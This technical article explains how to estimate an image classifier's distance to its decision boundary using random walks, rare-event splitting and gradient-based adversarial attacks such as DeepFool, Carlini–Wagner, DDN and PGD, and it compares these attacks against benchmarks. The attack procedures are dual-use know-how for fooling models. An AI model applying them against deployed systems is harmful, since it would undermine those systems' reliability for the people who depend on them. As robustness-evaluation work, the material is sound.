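With 400 steps of size 0.01, 100 walks without a crossing rule out a boundary closer than 0.43. This distance rises to 0.72 with 10,000 walks, and to only 0.93 with a million. Lengthening the walks is more effective than adding more of them, since four times as many steps double the excluded distance.

The limit of 3/N on the crossing probability holds for a boundary of any shape, but converting it to a distance requires assuming that the boundary is flat. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a differently labelled region made up of thin needles, which can come close to an input even though a random path is very unlikely to hit them. Without an assumption about the boundary's shape, no number of walks that fail to cross it gives a lower bound on its distance.

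### Ending a batch at the first crossing

A tester who wants an example of a changed label rather than a crossing fraction may run many walks in parallel and stop as soon as one crosses. *Universal Formula for Extreme First Passage Statistics of Diffusion* (2019) starts from the fact that the probability that none of N independent walks has crossed by step k is S(k)ᴺ, where S(k) is the probability that a single walk hasn't.

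The median time of the first crossing is the step k at which the probability that no walk has crossed is one half. For 100 walks in the worked example, this requires S(k) to be 0.9931, which happens after about 86 steps. The first walk to cross has a displacement of about 5.1, a large improvement on the 20.5 of a typical single walk but still 20 times the boundary distance.

Running more walks lowers the distance estimate very slowly. The first of a million walks to cross the boundary typically does so after about 25 steps, at a displacement of 2.8, which is still 11 times the true distance. The first crossing time shrinks only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of walks, because an early crossing requires a run of steps that nearly all point towards the boundary, and such runs rapidly become rarer as they get shorter.

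Misreading the crossing time instead makes the estimate too small. If the tester forgets that 86 steps was the shortest of 100 crossing times and puts it into the median formula, the estimated distance is 0.06, a quarter of the true value.

The correct conversion for 100 walks replaces the 0.674 in that formula with 2.70:

d ≈ 2.70 · s · √(first crossing time)

For 86 steps this gives a distance of 0.25. About half of all such batches give a distance between 0.23 and 0.27, and a typical batch needs only 8,600 label checks. Running the same 100 walks to the 400-step limit needs about 36,600 checks, and the estimate from the crossing fraction then has a standard error of 9%. The estimate from the shorter batch depends on one exceptional walk, so the tester can't use the rest of the batch to check whether the flat-boundary model fits.

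### The error from checking only at each step

The formulas so far ignore how far the last step overshoots the boundary. A continuous path could touch the boundary and return between two checks, so a walk checked only at its steps crosses slightly less often than the formulas predict.

Siegmund (1979), in *Corrected diffusion approximations in certain random walk problems*, derived correction terms for approximating random walks with continuous paths, and found in examples that these terms could make the approximation much more accurate. Siegmund's 1983 survey, *Corrected Diffusion Approximations and Their Applications*, explains the correction as a shift of the boundary. A walk with Gaussian steps crosses about as often as a continuous path would if the boundary were 0.583 step sizes farther away.

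The 0.583 is the average distance, in step sizes, by which a walk overshoots a faraway boundary. The mirror-image argument from the previous section applies at the point where the walk lands, so the formula uses that point instead of the boundary.

*Equidistant sampling for the maximum of a Brownian motion* derives the same number in a different way. If a tester looks at a continuous path only at equally spaced times, the largest value they see falls short of the true maximum by, on average, about 0.583 standard deviations of the movement between two looks. The exact constant is −ζ(1/2)/√(2π), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Some financial options pay out depending on whether a price, checked only at set times, reaches a barrier. To price these options, *A Continuity Correction for Discrete Barrier Options* (Broadie, Glasserman and Kou, 1997) uses this correction to shift the barrier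 in the formula for continuous checking.

For a boundary distance, the tester subtracts the shift at the end:

d = −s√K · Φ⁻¹(p/2) − 0.583s

In the worked example, the crossing fraction after 400 steps is about 20.1% instead of 21.1%. The uncorrected estimate is 0.256, and subtracting 0.006 gives 0.25. The same subtraction applies to the other distance formulas above. Leaving out the correction causes an error of 2%, which hardly matters with 100 walks, where the standard error is about 9%, but is more than twice the standard error with 10,000 walks.

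The correction makes larger steps practical. Sixteen steps of size 0.05 spread the walks as widely as 400 steps of size 0.01, with 25 times fewer label checks. The uncorrected estimate would be about 0.279, or 12% too high, but the tester knows the size of the error and can subtract it. Checking a walk of small steps only at every 25th step has the same effect, because 25 independent Gaussian steps of size 0.01 add up to one of size 0.05. The correction is less suitable for walks of few steps, because Siegmund's result is an approximation for walks of many steps. For a single step, the exact formula is the one for adding noise once, without the factor of two.

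### Long walks and the pixel range

The mean crossing time is infinite because walks can wander arbitrarily far from the boundary. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a walk that clips or reflects its values stays within a bounded range. *First-passage time statistics for non-linear diffusion* (2022) uses a particle held in a trap to illustrate the general point that an infinite mean hitting time becomes finite once the motion has a bounded domain. For images, the mean crossing time is likewise finite if some part of the pixel range has a different label.

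Even a finite average may not be useful, because a long walk inside the pixel range destroys the image. With reflection and a step size of 0.01, the expected difference between a pixel's value and mid-grey eventually halves about every 1,400 steps. After 10,000 steps, less than 1% of that difference remains, and each pixel is close to a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

A walk that crosses at this stage shows how the network classifies noise. If the network labels most noise images "bird", a walk from a picture of a cat will eventually change label however far the cat is from the boundary, while a walk from a picture of a bird may take extremely long even if the boundary is close. In the worked example with no pixel range, 20% of walks need more than 10,000 steps, so they would strongly influence an average despite having very little connection with the original image. A step limit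 of a few hundred excludes these walks and, according to the likelihood calculation, loses little information.

The DNA walks of Karr and colleagues illustrate the problem, although their classifier is not a neural network. All 600 walks crossed the decision boundary within their 2,000 steps, so no crossing time was censored. But Karr and colleagues recorded how many boundary points each walk found, not when it first crossed. Walks from ordinary sequences found about 118 points on average and never fewer than 28. One label change identifies at most two new points, so each of these walks changed label at least 14 times.

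Starting the walks on the boundary barely changed the average, which was 117. Karr and colleagues take this as further evidence that the boundary is thick and widespread, but walks long enough for the starting point to stop mattering would probably give the same result.

They also found that the classifier assigns nearly everything far from its training data to one class, adenovirus, which supports the second explanation. Two thirds of the walks started from sequences with one of the other two labels, so most of them would change label just by becoming random. The number of steps each walk took to first cross the boundary would be better evidence of how near the boundary was, particularly the share of walks that crossed within the first few dozen steps.

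### Splitting walks when crossings are rare

When steps are few or small, a walk may almost never cross the boundary. For an image at distance 1 from a flat boundary, only one walk in 1.7 million crosses within 400 steps of size 0.01. The easiest remedy is to take larger steps or more of them, which works well for a flat boundary. But walks that travel farther also reach more distant parts of the boundary, and the pixel range limits how far a walk can usefully go. A tester interested in small changes has to keep the noise small and find another way to observe rare crossings.

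Plain sampling needs a very large number of walks here. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, note that the number of samples needed for a given relative error is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of the event. A relative error of 10% requires about 100/p samples, or 175 million walks for the image at distance 1.

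Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of fairly common ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a version for simulated paths, which carries over directly to random walks:

1. Choose a measure of progress towards the event, and a series of levels between the start and the event.
2. Run a batch of walks, and save the state of each walk that reaches the first level.
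3. Start a new batch from randomly chosen saved states, giving each walk fresh random steps.
4. Repeat for each level, and multiply together the shares of walks that reached the next one.

A saved state must include the number of steps already taken, so the step limit still applies to the whole path. In the adaptive version, the algorithm sets the levels itself, typically by keeping a fixed fraction of the most advanced walks.

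For the image at distance 1, levels at distances of about 0.33, 0.52, 0.66, 0.78, 0.88 and 0.98 from the input would each be reached by a tenth of the walks that had reached the level before. About 57% of the walks at the last level would cross the boundary. The product, 0.1⁶ × 0.57, is the crossing probability, 5.7 in 10 million. In the ideal case where the walks in each batch are independent, seven batches of 10,000 walks would estimate it with an error of about 7%.

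The splitting levels get closer together because the walks that reach them have less time left. In practice, a tester doesn't know the distance to the boundary and needs another measure of progress, such as the gap between two class scores. Splitting therefore requires access to more than the predicted label, which can't define intermediate levels.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, brought adaptive splitting to neural networks. They estimate the probability that a single random change within a region flips the label, not the time a walk takes to cross the boundary. They measure progress by subtracting the original class's score from the highest score among the other classes, a difference that reaches zero when the label changes.

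Their algorithm draws 10,000 random points from the region, keeps the 10% with the highest measure, and copies those until there are 10,000 again. It then gives each copy up to a few thousand random moves, rejecting any that would take it below the level. Without these moves, the batch would consist of identical copies.

Webb and colleagues tested a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that its outputs should satisfy. Exact methods had shown that 172 of these could fail. Plain sampling with 10 billion points per property missed 8 of the 172 and took about three minutes per run. Splitting found failures for all 172, and a typical run took about three seconds. On image classifiers, including one with two million parameters, splitting gave estimates that matched those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. Splitting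 needed more random moves to reach the same accuracy on images with more pixels.

Splitting also needs a stopping rule. If no change in the region flips the label, the levels keep approaching zero and the estimated probability keeps falling. Webb and colleagues stop when the estimate drops below a chosen minimum, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ in one experiment, and report zero. This zero is a censored result, like a walk that reaches its step limit. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that label-changing inputs may exist in a part of the region too small for the algorithm to find. They add that the distance to the nearest such input may matter more than how common they are when the concern is a deliberate attacker.

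In the later paper *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use subset simulation, a closely related method from structural engineering, but measure progress by how close a learned representation of the input is to those of known failures. They tested their method on 100 images of handwritten digits with random perturbations. Using a million samples per image, the estimated average probability of a label change was 0.40%. Their method also gave 0.40%, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.96%.

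Plain sampling was enough to produce the reference figure, so an event with a probability of 0.4% isn't rare enough to need splitting. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about accuracy. The error would also look smaller if expressed as a distance, because for one flat boundary and Gaussian noise, the two probabilities would correspond to distances only 12% apart.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, with 95% confidence, the running estimate never reaches 20 times the probability it is estimating, provided the estimate at each level isn't too high on average. This holds wherever the tester stops, even at a level chosen after looking at the results. The true probability could still be much higher than the estimate. For a flat boundary, even a large error in the probability changes the distance only modestly. If the estimate for the image at distance 1 were 20 times too high, the true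 distance would be about 1.11.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to rare outputs of language models, using levels defined by increasingly severe responses. The search moves through a continuous space and rounds each point to the nearest actual words, so the severity score changes in jumps and many neighbouring points have the same score. This makes it harder to choose levels that separate those points.

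Importance sampling is another way to estimate the probability of rare events. It samples from a distribution that produces the event more often, then weights each sample to correct for the change. Bai and colleagues centre the new distribution on the most probable point at which the event occurs, or on several such points if the region's shape requires it. For Gaussian noise of equal size in every pixel, the most probable point with a different label is the one nearest the input. The method can estimate the probability of a label change efficiently, but it has to find that nearest point, and so solve the boundary-distance problem, before it starts sampling.

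## How gradient-based attacks estimate the distance

A gradient-based minimum-norm attack uses the gradient to find the small change to the input that reduces the difference between two class scores fastest, whereas a random walk moves towards the boundary only by chance.

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network, which computes the scores, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient of one score or of the difference between two. Benchmarks usually count each pass as one query, so a gradient step counts as two queries and a random walk's label check counts as one.

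### DeepFool

DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the exact formula for a linear classifier over and over. If the predicted class is l, let gⱼ be the score of class l minus the score of class j. This gap stays positive until class j overtakes class l. DeepFool starts at the image and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gap gⱼ and its gradient ∇gⱼ at the current point, for every other class j.
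2. Treat each gap as linear, which puts the boundary with class j at a distance of gⱼ/‖∇gⱼ‖.
3. Choose the class with the smallest distance and change the image by −gⱼ∇gⱼ/‖∇gⱼ‖².
4. Check the label, and return to step 1 if it hasn't changed.

DeepFool aims each step at the boundary itself, so it lengthens the change, typically by 2%, to make sure that the input ends up on the other side.

In a made-up example, a classifier labels a two-pixel image, with values 0.6 and 0.8, as a cat. The score gap between "cat" and "dog" is 1, with gradient (3, 4), and the gap between "cat" and "bird" is 0.6, with gradient (0, 2). Dividing each gap by the length of its gradient gives estimated distances of 1/5 = 0.2 for "dog" and 0.6/2 = 0.3 for "bird". DeepFool therefore steps toward "dog", even though "bird" has a higher score than "dog". The step is −(3, 4)/25, which darkens the pixels by 0.12 and 0.16.

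If the gap were linear, the image would now lie on the boundary. Suppose instead that the cat–dog gap also includes a term equal to five times the squared distance from the original image. After the first step, the gap is then 0.2 and its slope has fallen from 5 to 3. The second step is 0.2/3, or 0.067, long, and the third is 0.01. The total is now 0.276, which matches the true distance to three decimal places, and the extra 2% moves the image past the boundary to a distance of 0.282.

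For the flat boundary of the worked example, DeepFool needs a single step and returns 0.25, or 0.255 with the extra 2%. It also takes little compute on real networks. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) puts the typical number of steps at about three, which comes to roughly 60 passes for a classifier with ten classes.

DeepFool's weakness is that it computes each step from the current point without using the original image. If the path bends, later steps don't correct it back towards the original image, and the search ends as soon as the label changes. Brau and colleagues stress that DeepFool guarantees a change that flips the label, but not the shortest one.

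### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 weighs the length of the change against the score gap throughout the search. In the version that Brau and colleagues use, it minimises

‖r‖ + c · max(0, g(x + r))

where g is the score of the original class minus the highest score among the other classes. The second term is positive until the label changes and zero afterwards. Beyond the boundary only the length counts, so the search moves back towards the original image.

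The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In the linear two-pixel classifier from the first section, the boundary is 0.2 away and the gap has a slope of 5. Moving a distance t towards the boundary adds t to the first term and takes 5ct off the second. If c is below 0.2, moving increases the sum of the terms, so the best change is zero. If c is above 0.2, the best change reaches the boundary and has length 0.2.

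A very large c is also a problem in practice, because the gap dominates the gradient until the label changes and the length has little influence on where the search crosses a curved boundary. The right value of c depends on the slope of the gap, which varies between images. The attack therefore repeats the minimisation for several values of c, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure, and keeps the shortest change that flipped the label.

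This makes the attack slow. Brau and colleagues tried 12 values of c with up to 10,000 gradient steps each, or as many as 120,000 steps per image. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) found that the Carlini–Wagner attack tended to give the shortest Euclidean changes of the attacks they compared. However, it took about 40 times as long as a simple gradient search that was sometimes better.

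### Adjusting the allowed length during the search

Rony and colleagues' Decoupling Direction and Norm attack (DDN) does not use the constant c. It keeps a radius around the original image. At each step, the attack moves the image along the gradient, then rescales the total change to the length of the radius, so the gradient determines only the direction of the change. If the resulting image has a different label, the radius shrinks for the next step, and if not, it grows.

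In the worked example, if the radius starts at 1 and changes by 5% at each step, the first 27 reductions bring it to 0.2503. The next reduction leaves the image short of the boundary, and from then on the radius moves back and forth between about 0.24 and 0.26. The attack reports the shortest successful change, 0.2503. The search takes about 30 gradients, but unlike DeepFool, it can keep improving the direction after the label first changes.

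Later attacks refine how the radius changes. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to other norms. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine FMN's approach with a fixed-budget attack. Their version sets the first radius from the linear estimate of the distance. It then shrinks the radius towards the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far, or expands it if the label hasn't changed. The adjustments get smaller as the search proceeds, so the radius doesn't keep swinging by 5%.

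### Getting a distance from a fixed-budget attack

Many well-known attacks answer a different question, which is whether any change within a given distance ε flips the label. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD). He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, give its update as

y ← Proj[y + α · sign(∇J(y))]

where J is the training loss, which rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability, and α is the step size. Proj moves a point that has left the allowed region back into it. PGD starts from a random point in the region and takes a fixed number of such steps. Taking the sign of the gradient suits the maximum norm, and the Euclidean version divides the gradient by its length instead.

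Nothing in this update makes the change shorter, so PGD often uses most of its budget even when the boundary is much closer. The usual summary of its results, the share of images that keep the correct label, also hides differences in distance. In an example from Siedel and colleagues, a classifier that resists every change up to just below the budget scores 0%, the same as one that resists none.

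Searching over budgets turns a fixed-budget attack into a distance estimator. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) start with a Euclidean budget of 1, halve it after each success and double it after each failure. Once they have a budget that works and one that doesn't, they switch to binary search between the two. They allow ten runs in total.

In the worked example, the attack succeeds with budgets of 1 and 0.5 but fails with 0.25, which only reaches the boundary without crossing it. Testing seven midpoints then narrows the interval from 0.25–0.5 to 0.25–0.252, and the search returns 0.252. If the 2,000 queries are split evenly, each of the ten runs gets 200, enough for about 100 gradient steps.

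The upper end of that interval is more trustworthy than the lower end, because it comes from a real change of label, while the lower end means only that one run of PGD failed to find one. If PGD misses a label change at 0.3 because it ran out of steps, the search moves on to larger budgets and never tries 0.3 or anything smaller again.

Siedel and colleagues use a simpler method, taking one small PGD step at a time and stopping when the label first changes. With their Euclidean step length of 0.005, reaching a boundary 0.25 away takes about 50 steps, and the last step overshoots by at most 0.005 if the boundary is flat. Larger steps gave longer distance estimates that clustered around certain values, because the method checks the label only after each step. Smaller steps gave shorter estimates but took more time.

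They ran this search and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and kept the shorter of the two distances for each image. The average distance was 0.15 for an ordinary network, 0.31 for one trained on randomly altered images and 1.78 for one trained on attacked images.

### How close attacks come to the best known distance

Nobody knows the true boundary distance for most images, so benchmarks compare each attack with the smallest change that any attack has found. Cinà and colleagues used this comparison to test 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 queries per image. They recorded the smallest change each attack found during its run, because many implementations return only the last one.

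Their score, called optimality, compares areas under curves that plot the share of images still correctly classified against the allowed distance. For the images that the network classifies correctly, this amounts to

(ε₀ − average distance from the attack) / (ε₀ − average best known distance)

where ε₀ is the largest best known distance, and any longer distance counts as ε₀. An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 100%. Misclassified images count as distance zero in these curves, whatever their boundary distance.

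A score of 93% doesn't mean that the distances are 7% too long. For example, if the best known distances averaged 0.2 and the largest was 0.6, a score of 93% would correspond to an average distance of 0.228, which is 14% too long.

The table gives results from Cinà and colleagues for Euclidean distances, averaged over five CIFAR-10 classifiers. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and here it is combined with the search over budgets. The DeepFool row uses the implementation in the Foolbox software library.

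| Attack | Passes per image | Running time | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 1,996 | 278 s | 92.9% |
| APGD with budget search | 1,530 | 709 s | 92.9% |
| FMN | 1,996 | 275 s | 90.8% |
| DeepFool | 511 | 21 s | 40.6% |

DeepFool is about 13 times faster than DDN but far less accurate. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, the best attacks came closer to the best known distances, and one variant of APGD scored 98.1%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so each missed some shorter changes that others found.

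The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of attack. For distances measured as the sum of absolute changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while another library's version scored about 26%. The lower-scoring version restarted the attack five times by default and used up its queries before trying smaller budgets. Siedel and colleagues found that PGD in the same library continued to its full budget after the label changed, which makes it useless for measuring distance.

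Different attacks fail on different images, so it helps to run several and keep the shortest change for each image. Scionis and colleagues used 17 classifiers built to resist attacks to choose combinations of attacks automatically, then tested the combinations on 13 other classifiers. For Euclidean distances, the average optimality on those 13 was 98.8% with 4,000 queries per image and 99.6% with 12,000.

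They also compared their combinations with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that tests one budget at a time. The 4,000-query combination did at least as well on 12 of the 13 classifiers. AutoAttack's distances had to be interpolated between ten budgets, so the comparison is somewhat rough.

All these scores measure how close an attack comes to the best attack in the pool. If every attack in the pool misses an image's nearest boundary point, the best known distance is too large, and the score doesn't show this.

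### Checks against better references

Carlini, Katz and colleagues made the strongest check, described in the first section, by comparing the attack's changes with proved minima. The changes were about 10% longer than the minima on average. For networks much larger than their small digit classifier, researchers have to use a slower and more thorough search as the reference.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested both the linear estimate of the distance, which equals the length of DeepFool's first step, and the gradient's direction. They compared the results with the closest boundary points found by several optimisation programs. The linear estimate was often far too short, but when they followed the gradient's direction until the label changed, the distance averaged only 1.06 times that to the closest known point. If the boundary were flat, a direction about 19 degrees away from the shortest path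 would give the same ratio. The gradient therefore gave the direction much more accurately than the distance, although in 7% of cases the line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

Their network was an easy case, with only 200 inputs and a smooth activation function. Brau and colleagues ran a similar line search on four image classifiers, using a Carlini–Wagner-style search as the reference. Following the initial gradient gave average distances 24% to 122% longer than the reference, with the largest excess on CIFAR-10. DeepFool, which recomputes the gradient at each step, gave average distances 20% to 47% longer. The true excess could be larger, because the reference search also gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

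Brau and colleagues also proved a limit on the error for images close to the boundary. Let t be the distance to the boundary along the initial gradient direction and d the true distance. For a smooth classifier whose gradient is never zero on the boundary, and any ρ between √2 and 2, there is a zone around the boundary in which

t/ρ < d ≤ t

If a line search gives t = 0.15 for an image in the zone for ρ = 1.46, the image's true distance is between 0.103 and 0.15. A line search normally gives only an upper bound, but in this zone it also gives a lower bound. The proof works because, close to a smooth boundary, the boundary is nearly flat and the gradient is almost perpendicular to it. The guaranteed zone is wide if the score gap is steep and its slope changes slowly, and it is unlimited for a linear classifier.

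It is hard to know whether an image is in the zone. The zone's width depends on the network's slopes and curvature over a whole region, which are hard to compute for a deep network, so Brau and colleagues estimated it from test images. On CIFAR-10, the inequality first failed at a distance of 0.13, while the average reference distance was 0.49, so the bound would cover only images much closer to the boundary than average. Even within the estimated zone, attacks broke the lower bound for one image on CIFAR-10 and one on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The theorem is sound, but estimating the zone from samples doesn't guarantee that the bound holds throughout it.

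*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, November 2026) measured how far the linear approximation holds in four ImageNet classifiers. For each image, the researchers found the smallest change at which the response of the network's internal features differed from the linear prediction by more than a 10% tolerance, in size or direction. Along DeepFool's first step, the median change was at most 0.04 grey levels, where one grey level is one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

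DeepFool's first step had a median size of 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels, or a Euclidean length of about 0.09 to 0.20 for images of this size. In 77% to 90% of images, the step was longer than the range over which the linear prediction held. The first step would have changed every label if the prediction had been exact, but it changed between 8.5% and 39.4% of them, depending on the classifier.

Most of these first steps were too short, but the median step changed the score gap by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, and further steps made up the rest. DeepFool typically needed one step if the linear prediction held over the whole first step, and three or four if the first step was more than ten times longer than the distance over which the prediction held. The final change was typically within 0.6% of the length of the shortest change in the same direction that reaches the boundary. DeepFool's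 repeated steps therefore correct the error in length very well, and most of the excess that Brau and colleagues measured probably comes from moving toward the wrong part of the boundary.

### Vanishing and masked gradients

A gradient-based attack has no direction to follow if the gradient is zero. Burfitt and colleagues ran into this in their March 2026 study of boundary volume, which used the fast gradient sign method, a one-step version of PGD. When they kept training networks long after the test loss had reached its minimum, points away from the boundary increasingly had tiny loss gradients, many of which the computer rounded to zero. The attack then became much less effective, except near the training data. They advise using a different attack farther from the training data.

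The usual training loss explains much of this. With two classes and a score gap of g, the gradient of the loss is

−∇g / (1 + eᵍ)

When the gap is 20, the loss gradient is about half a billion times smaller than the gradient of the gap. When the gap is around 100, the loss gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Taking the sign of a tiny gradient, or dividing it by its length, restores a useful step, but neither helps once the gradient has been rounded to zero.

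DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack avoid this problem because they use the score gap instead of the loss. The same difference may explain a large discrepancy in Cinà and colleagues' ImageNet results. The original APGD code, which used the training loss, had a Euclidean optimality of 36.2%, while a version that used a ratio of score differences reached 95.9%. But if the scores themselves are flat around an image, the gradient of the score gap vanishes too.

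Some defences mask the gradient without moving the boundary much. For example, if a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 64 levels, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A slightly larger change can still flip the label. A gradient-based attack may fail at every budget, and a tester could mistake the failure for robustness. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations, which contain only gradient-based attacks, don't reliably evaluate such defences.

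With no limit on distance, a working attack should be able to change the label of almost any image, so a low success rate points to a fault in the attack, its settings or the gradient. Cinà and colleagues measured this rate for each attack, and one implementation succeeded only 38% of the time on CIFAR-10.

### Too few steps, local minima and overshoot

An attack can also run out of steps before it reaches the boundary. Siedel and colleagues allowed 500 steps of 0.005 each for ordinary networks, so the attack couldn't reach a boundary more than 2.5 away. This wasn't enough for the network trained on attacked images, so they raised the limit to 10,000 steps.

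Like a censored walk, a search that stops without a label change gives no upper bound on the distance. Leaving out the images where this happens makes the average distance too small, because they tend to be far from the boundary. Siedel and colleagues plot these images at the largest distance found for any other image, which could still be too small. The curves that Cinà and colleagues use handle the problem better, because an image without a label change counts as unchanged at every distance.

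Local minima are harder to detect. An attack may reach a boundary point that no small adjustment can improve, even though another part of the boundary is closer. Suppose an image of a cat is 0.25 from the boundary with "dog" and 0.4 from the boundary with "bird", and both score gaps are 1. The dog gap has a slope of only 1 at the image and steepens closer to the boundary, so its estimated distance is 1. The bird gap has a constant slope of 2.5, so its estimated distance is 0.4. DeepFool therefore moves towards "bird", changes the label in one step and returns 0.4 instead of the true distance, 0.25.

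Attacks reduce the risk of stopping at a local minimum by starting from several random points or aiming at each of the other classes in turn. These repeated runs take up much of the computation needed for an accurate estimate. The Euclidean combination of Scionis and colleagues uses 8,700 of its 12,000 queries on random restarts and runs aimed at particular classes. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that their optimisation programs nearly always arrived at the same point, and that one type of program found a closer point for fewer than 5% of images. This agreement is encouraging, but all the programs started from the same image, so they could have reached the same local minimum.

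Overshoot is the easiest error to correct. A step that ends past the boundary makes the estimated distance slightly too long, and bisection along the line back to the original image removes the excess. This works much better for gradient-based attacks than for a random walk, because an attack's line runs roughly perpendicular to the boundary. But a large step can also jump over a thin region with a different label, and bisection can't recover a region that the search didn't detect.

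### What a random walk can and cannot replace

A random walk doesn't use gradients, so masking them has no effect on it. In the worked example, about a fifth of walks cross the boundary within 400 steps, whether the score gap falls steadily or stays flat until just before the label changes. If a gradient-based attack fails on an image but many short walks change its label, the attack has almost certainly missed a nearby part of the boundary.

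The reverse does not hold, because a walk can easily miss the nearest boundary point. Suppose the only region with a different label is a ball of radius 0.1 whose surface comes within 0.25 of the image. Each walk's first step takes it about 0.55 from the image, past the far side of the ball, and in 3,072 dimensions it almost never returns. An attack with a usable gradient could still find the ball.

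*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) describes the Langevin adversarial sample search, which adds Gaussian noise to each small step along the sign of the gradient. The search keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value and stops when the label changes or the steps run out. Like PGD, it shows only whether it found a label change within that limit, so a tester would need to repeat it with different limits to estimate the distance to the boundary.

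Where the gradient is zero, the noise keeps the search going as an ordinary random walk until it reaches a point with a usable gradient. Noise can also move the search out of a shallow local minimum, but it doesn't help much against a strong gradient that points the wrong way.

Adding noise to the gradient steps increases the displacement. In a Euclidean version of the worked example, with a gradient step of length 0.01 and noise of 0.01 per value, the search crosses the boundary after about 25 steps, compared with 1,370 for the random walk. The displacement is about 2.8, which is less than the random walk's 20.5 but 11 times the true distance. Cutting the noise to 0.001 per value reduces the displacement to about 0.37. A tester can use the noise to find a label change, then run a noise-free attack from that point to reduce the displacement.

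## Why random walks report longer distances in high dimensions

In the worked example, a gradient-based attack finds a label change at a distance of 0.25 from the image, while a typical random walk finds one at 20.5. The 82-fold difference comes from the number of input values and would remain even with unlimited computing power and a flat boundary.

In this section, D is the number of input values, d is the boundary distance, and n is the unit vector that points from the image straight towards a flat boundary.

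### The distance along a random direction

Suppose a tester moves the image in a straight line along a unit vector u. Moving it by a length t brings it t(u·n) closer to the boundary, where u·n is the cosine of the angle between the line and the shortest route. The image reaches the boundary when this progress equals d, so the distance along the line is

d / (u·n)

A line at 60 degrees to the shortest route reaches the boundary at twice the distance, and a line at 89.3 degrees reaches it at 82 times the distance. If u·n is negative, the line leads away from the boundary, so the tester has to follow it in the opposite direction.

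Let u be a unit vector in a random direction and n the unit vector along the shortest route to the boundary. The squares of u's components along D perpendicular axes add up to 1, and n can be one of those axes. Since u is equally likely to point in any direction, each squared component has the same average, 1/D, so u·n is typically about 1/√D in size. The boundary is therefore about √D times as far away along a random line as along the shortest route.

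When D is large, u·n is close to Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√D, so its size is below 0.674/√D half the time. The median distance along a random line is therefore d√D/0.674, or about

1.48 · √D · d

A random walk gives the same figure, although its path isn't straight. Half the walks have crossed the boundary by the time s√k reaches d/0.674. The displacement after k steps is about s√(Dk), so the step size cancels out and the displacement at that point is about 1.48√D · d. In the limit of small steps the match is exact, because the points where walks first cross a flat boundary have the same probability distribution as the points where random straight lines meet it.

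The table gives the factor for four input sizes under the flat-boundary model. The exact values are for a walk with very small steps.

| Input values | Example | 1.48√D | Exact median factor | Median displacement if d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two-pixel image | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 784 | Grey image, 28 by 28 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 10.4 |
| 3,072 | Colour image, 32 by 32 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 20.5 |
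| 150,528 | Colour image, 224 by 224 | 575 | 575 | 144 |

The formula is an approximation for large D. It is accurate to within 0.1% at D = 784, but it fails for two pixels because u·n is then far from Gaussian. With two pixels, the inputs lie in a plane, where half of all lines are within 45 degrees of the shortest route, so the median factor is √2.

Individual walks vary widely around the median. In the worked example, the middle half cross the boundary at displacements between 12 and 43. The average displacement and the average crossing time are both infinite.

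The factor √D can also be derived without probability. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove a limit on how many mutually perpendicular directions can each have a given alignment with a gradient. For a flat boundary, this means at most (r/d)² mutually perpendicular changes of length r can each reach the boundary. In the worked example, at most 16 of the 3,072 perpendicular directions can reach the boundary at length 1. All 3,072 can reach it only if the length is at least √D · d, or 13.9.

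### Why more walks do not close the gap

Running more walks makes the median displacement more precise, but the median converges to 20.5 rather than the true boundary distance of 0.25. A walk ends within twice the true distance only if it crosses the boundary at a point less than 60 degrees from the shortest route. Even with very small steps, fewer than one walk in 10¹⁹³ would do this.

The crossing fraction of the same walks still gives 0.25, because it depends only on movement along n, while the displacement also includes movement along the 3,071 directions perpendicular to n.

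Adding inputs that the classifier ignores increases the distance a random walk reports without changing the distance to the boundary. If a tester attaches 3,072 irrelevant values to the image and perturbs those as well, the boundary distance is still 0.25, and an attack still finds it because the gradient is zero for every added value. The median crossing time is still about 1,370 steps, and 21% of walks still cross within 400 steps. But the median displacement rises from 20.5 to 29.

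The factor √D disappears if the tester measures the change per value instead of the total length. When half the walks have crossed, each value has typically moved by 1.48d, or 0.37, regardless of image size. The shortest change, spread evenly, moves each value by d/√D, which is 0.0045 for 3,072 values and 0.0006 for 150,528. For a fixed boundary distance, a larger image therefore doesn't need stronger noise per value to cross the boundary, but the smallest change that crosses it becomes harder to see.

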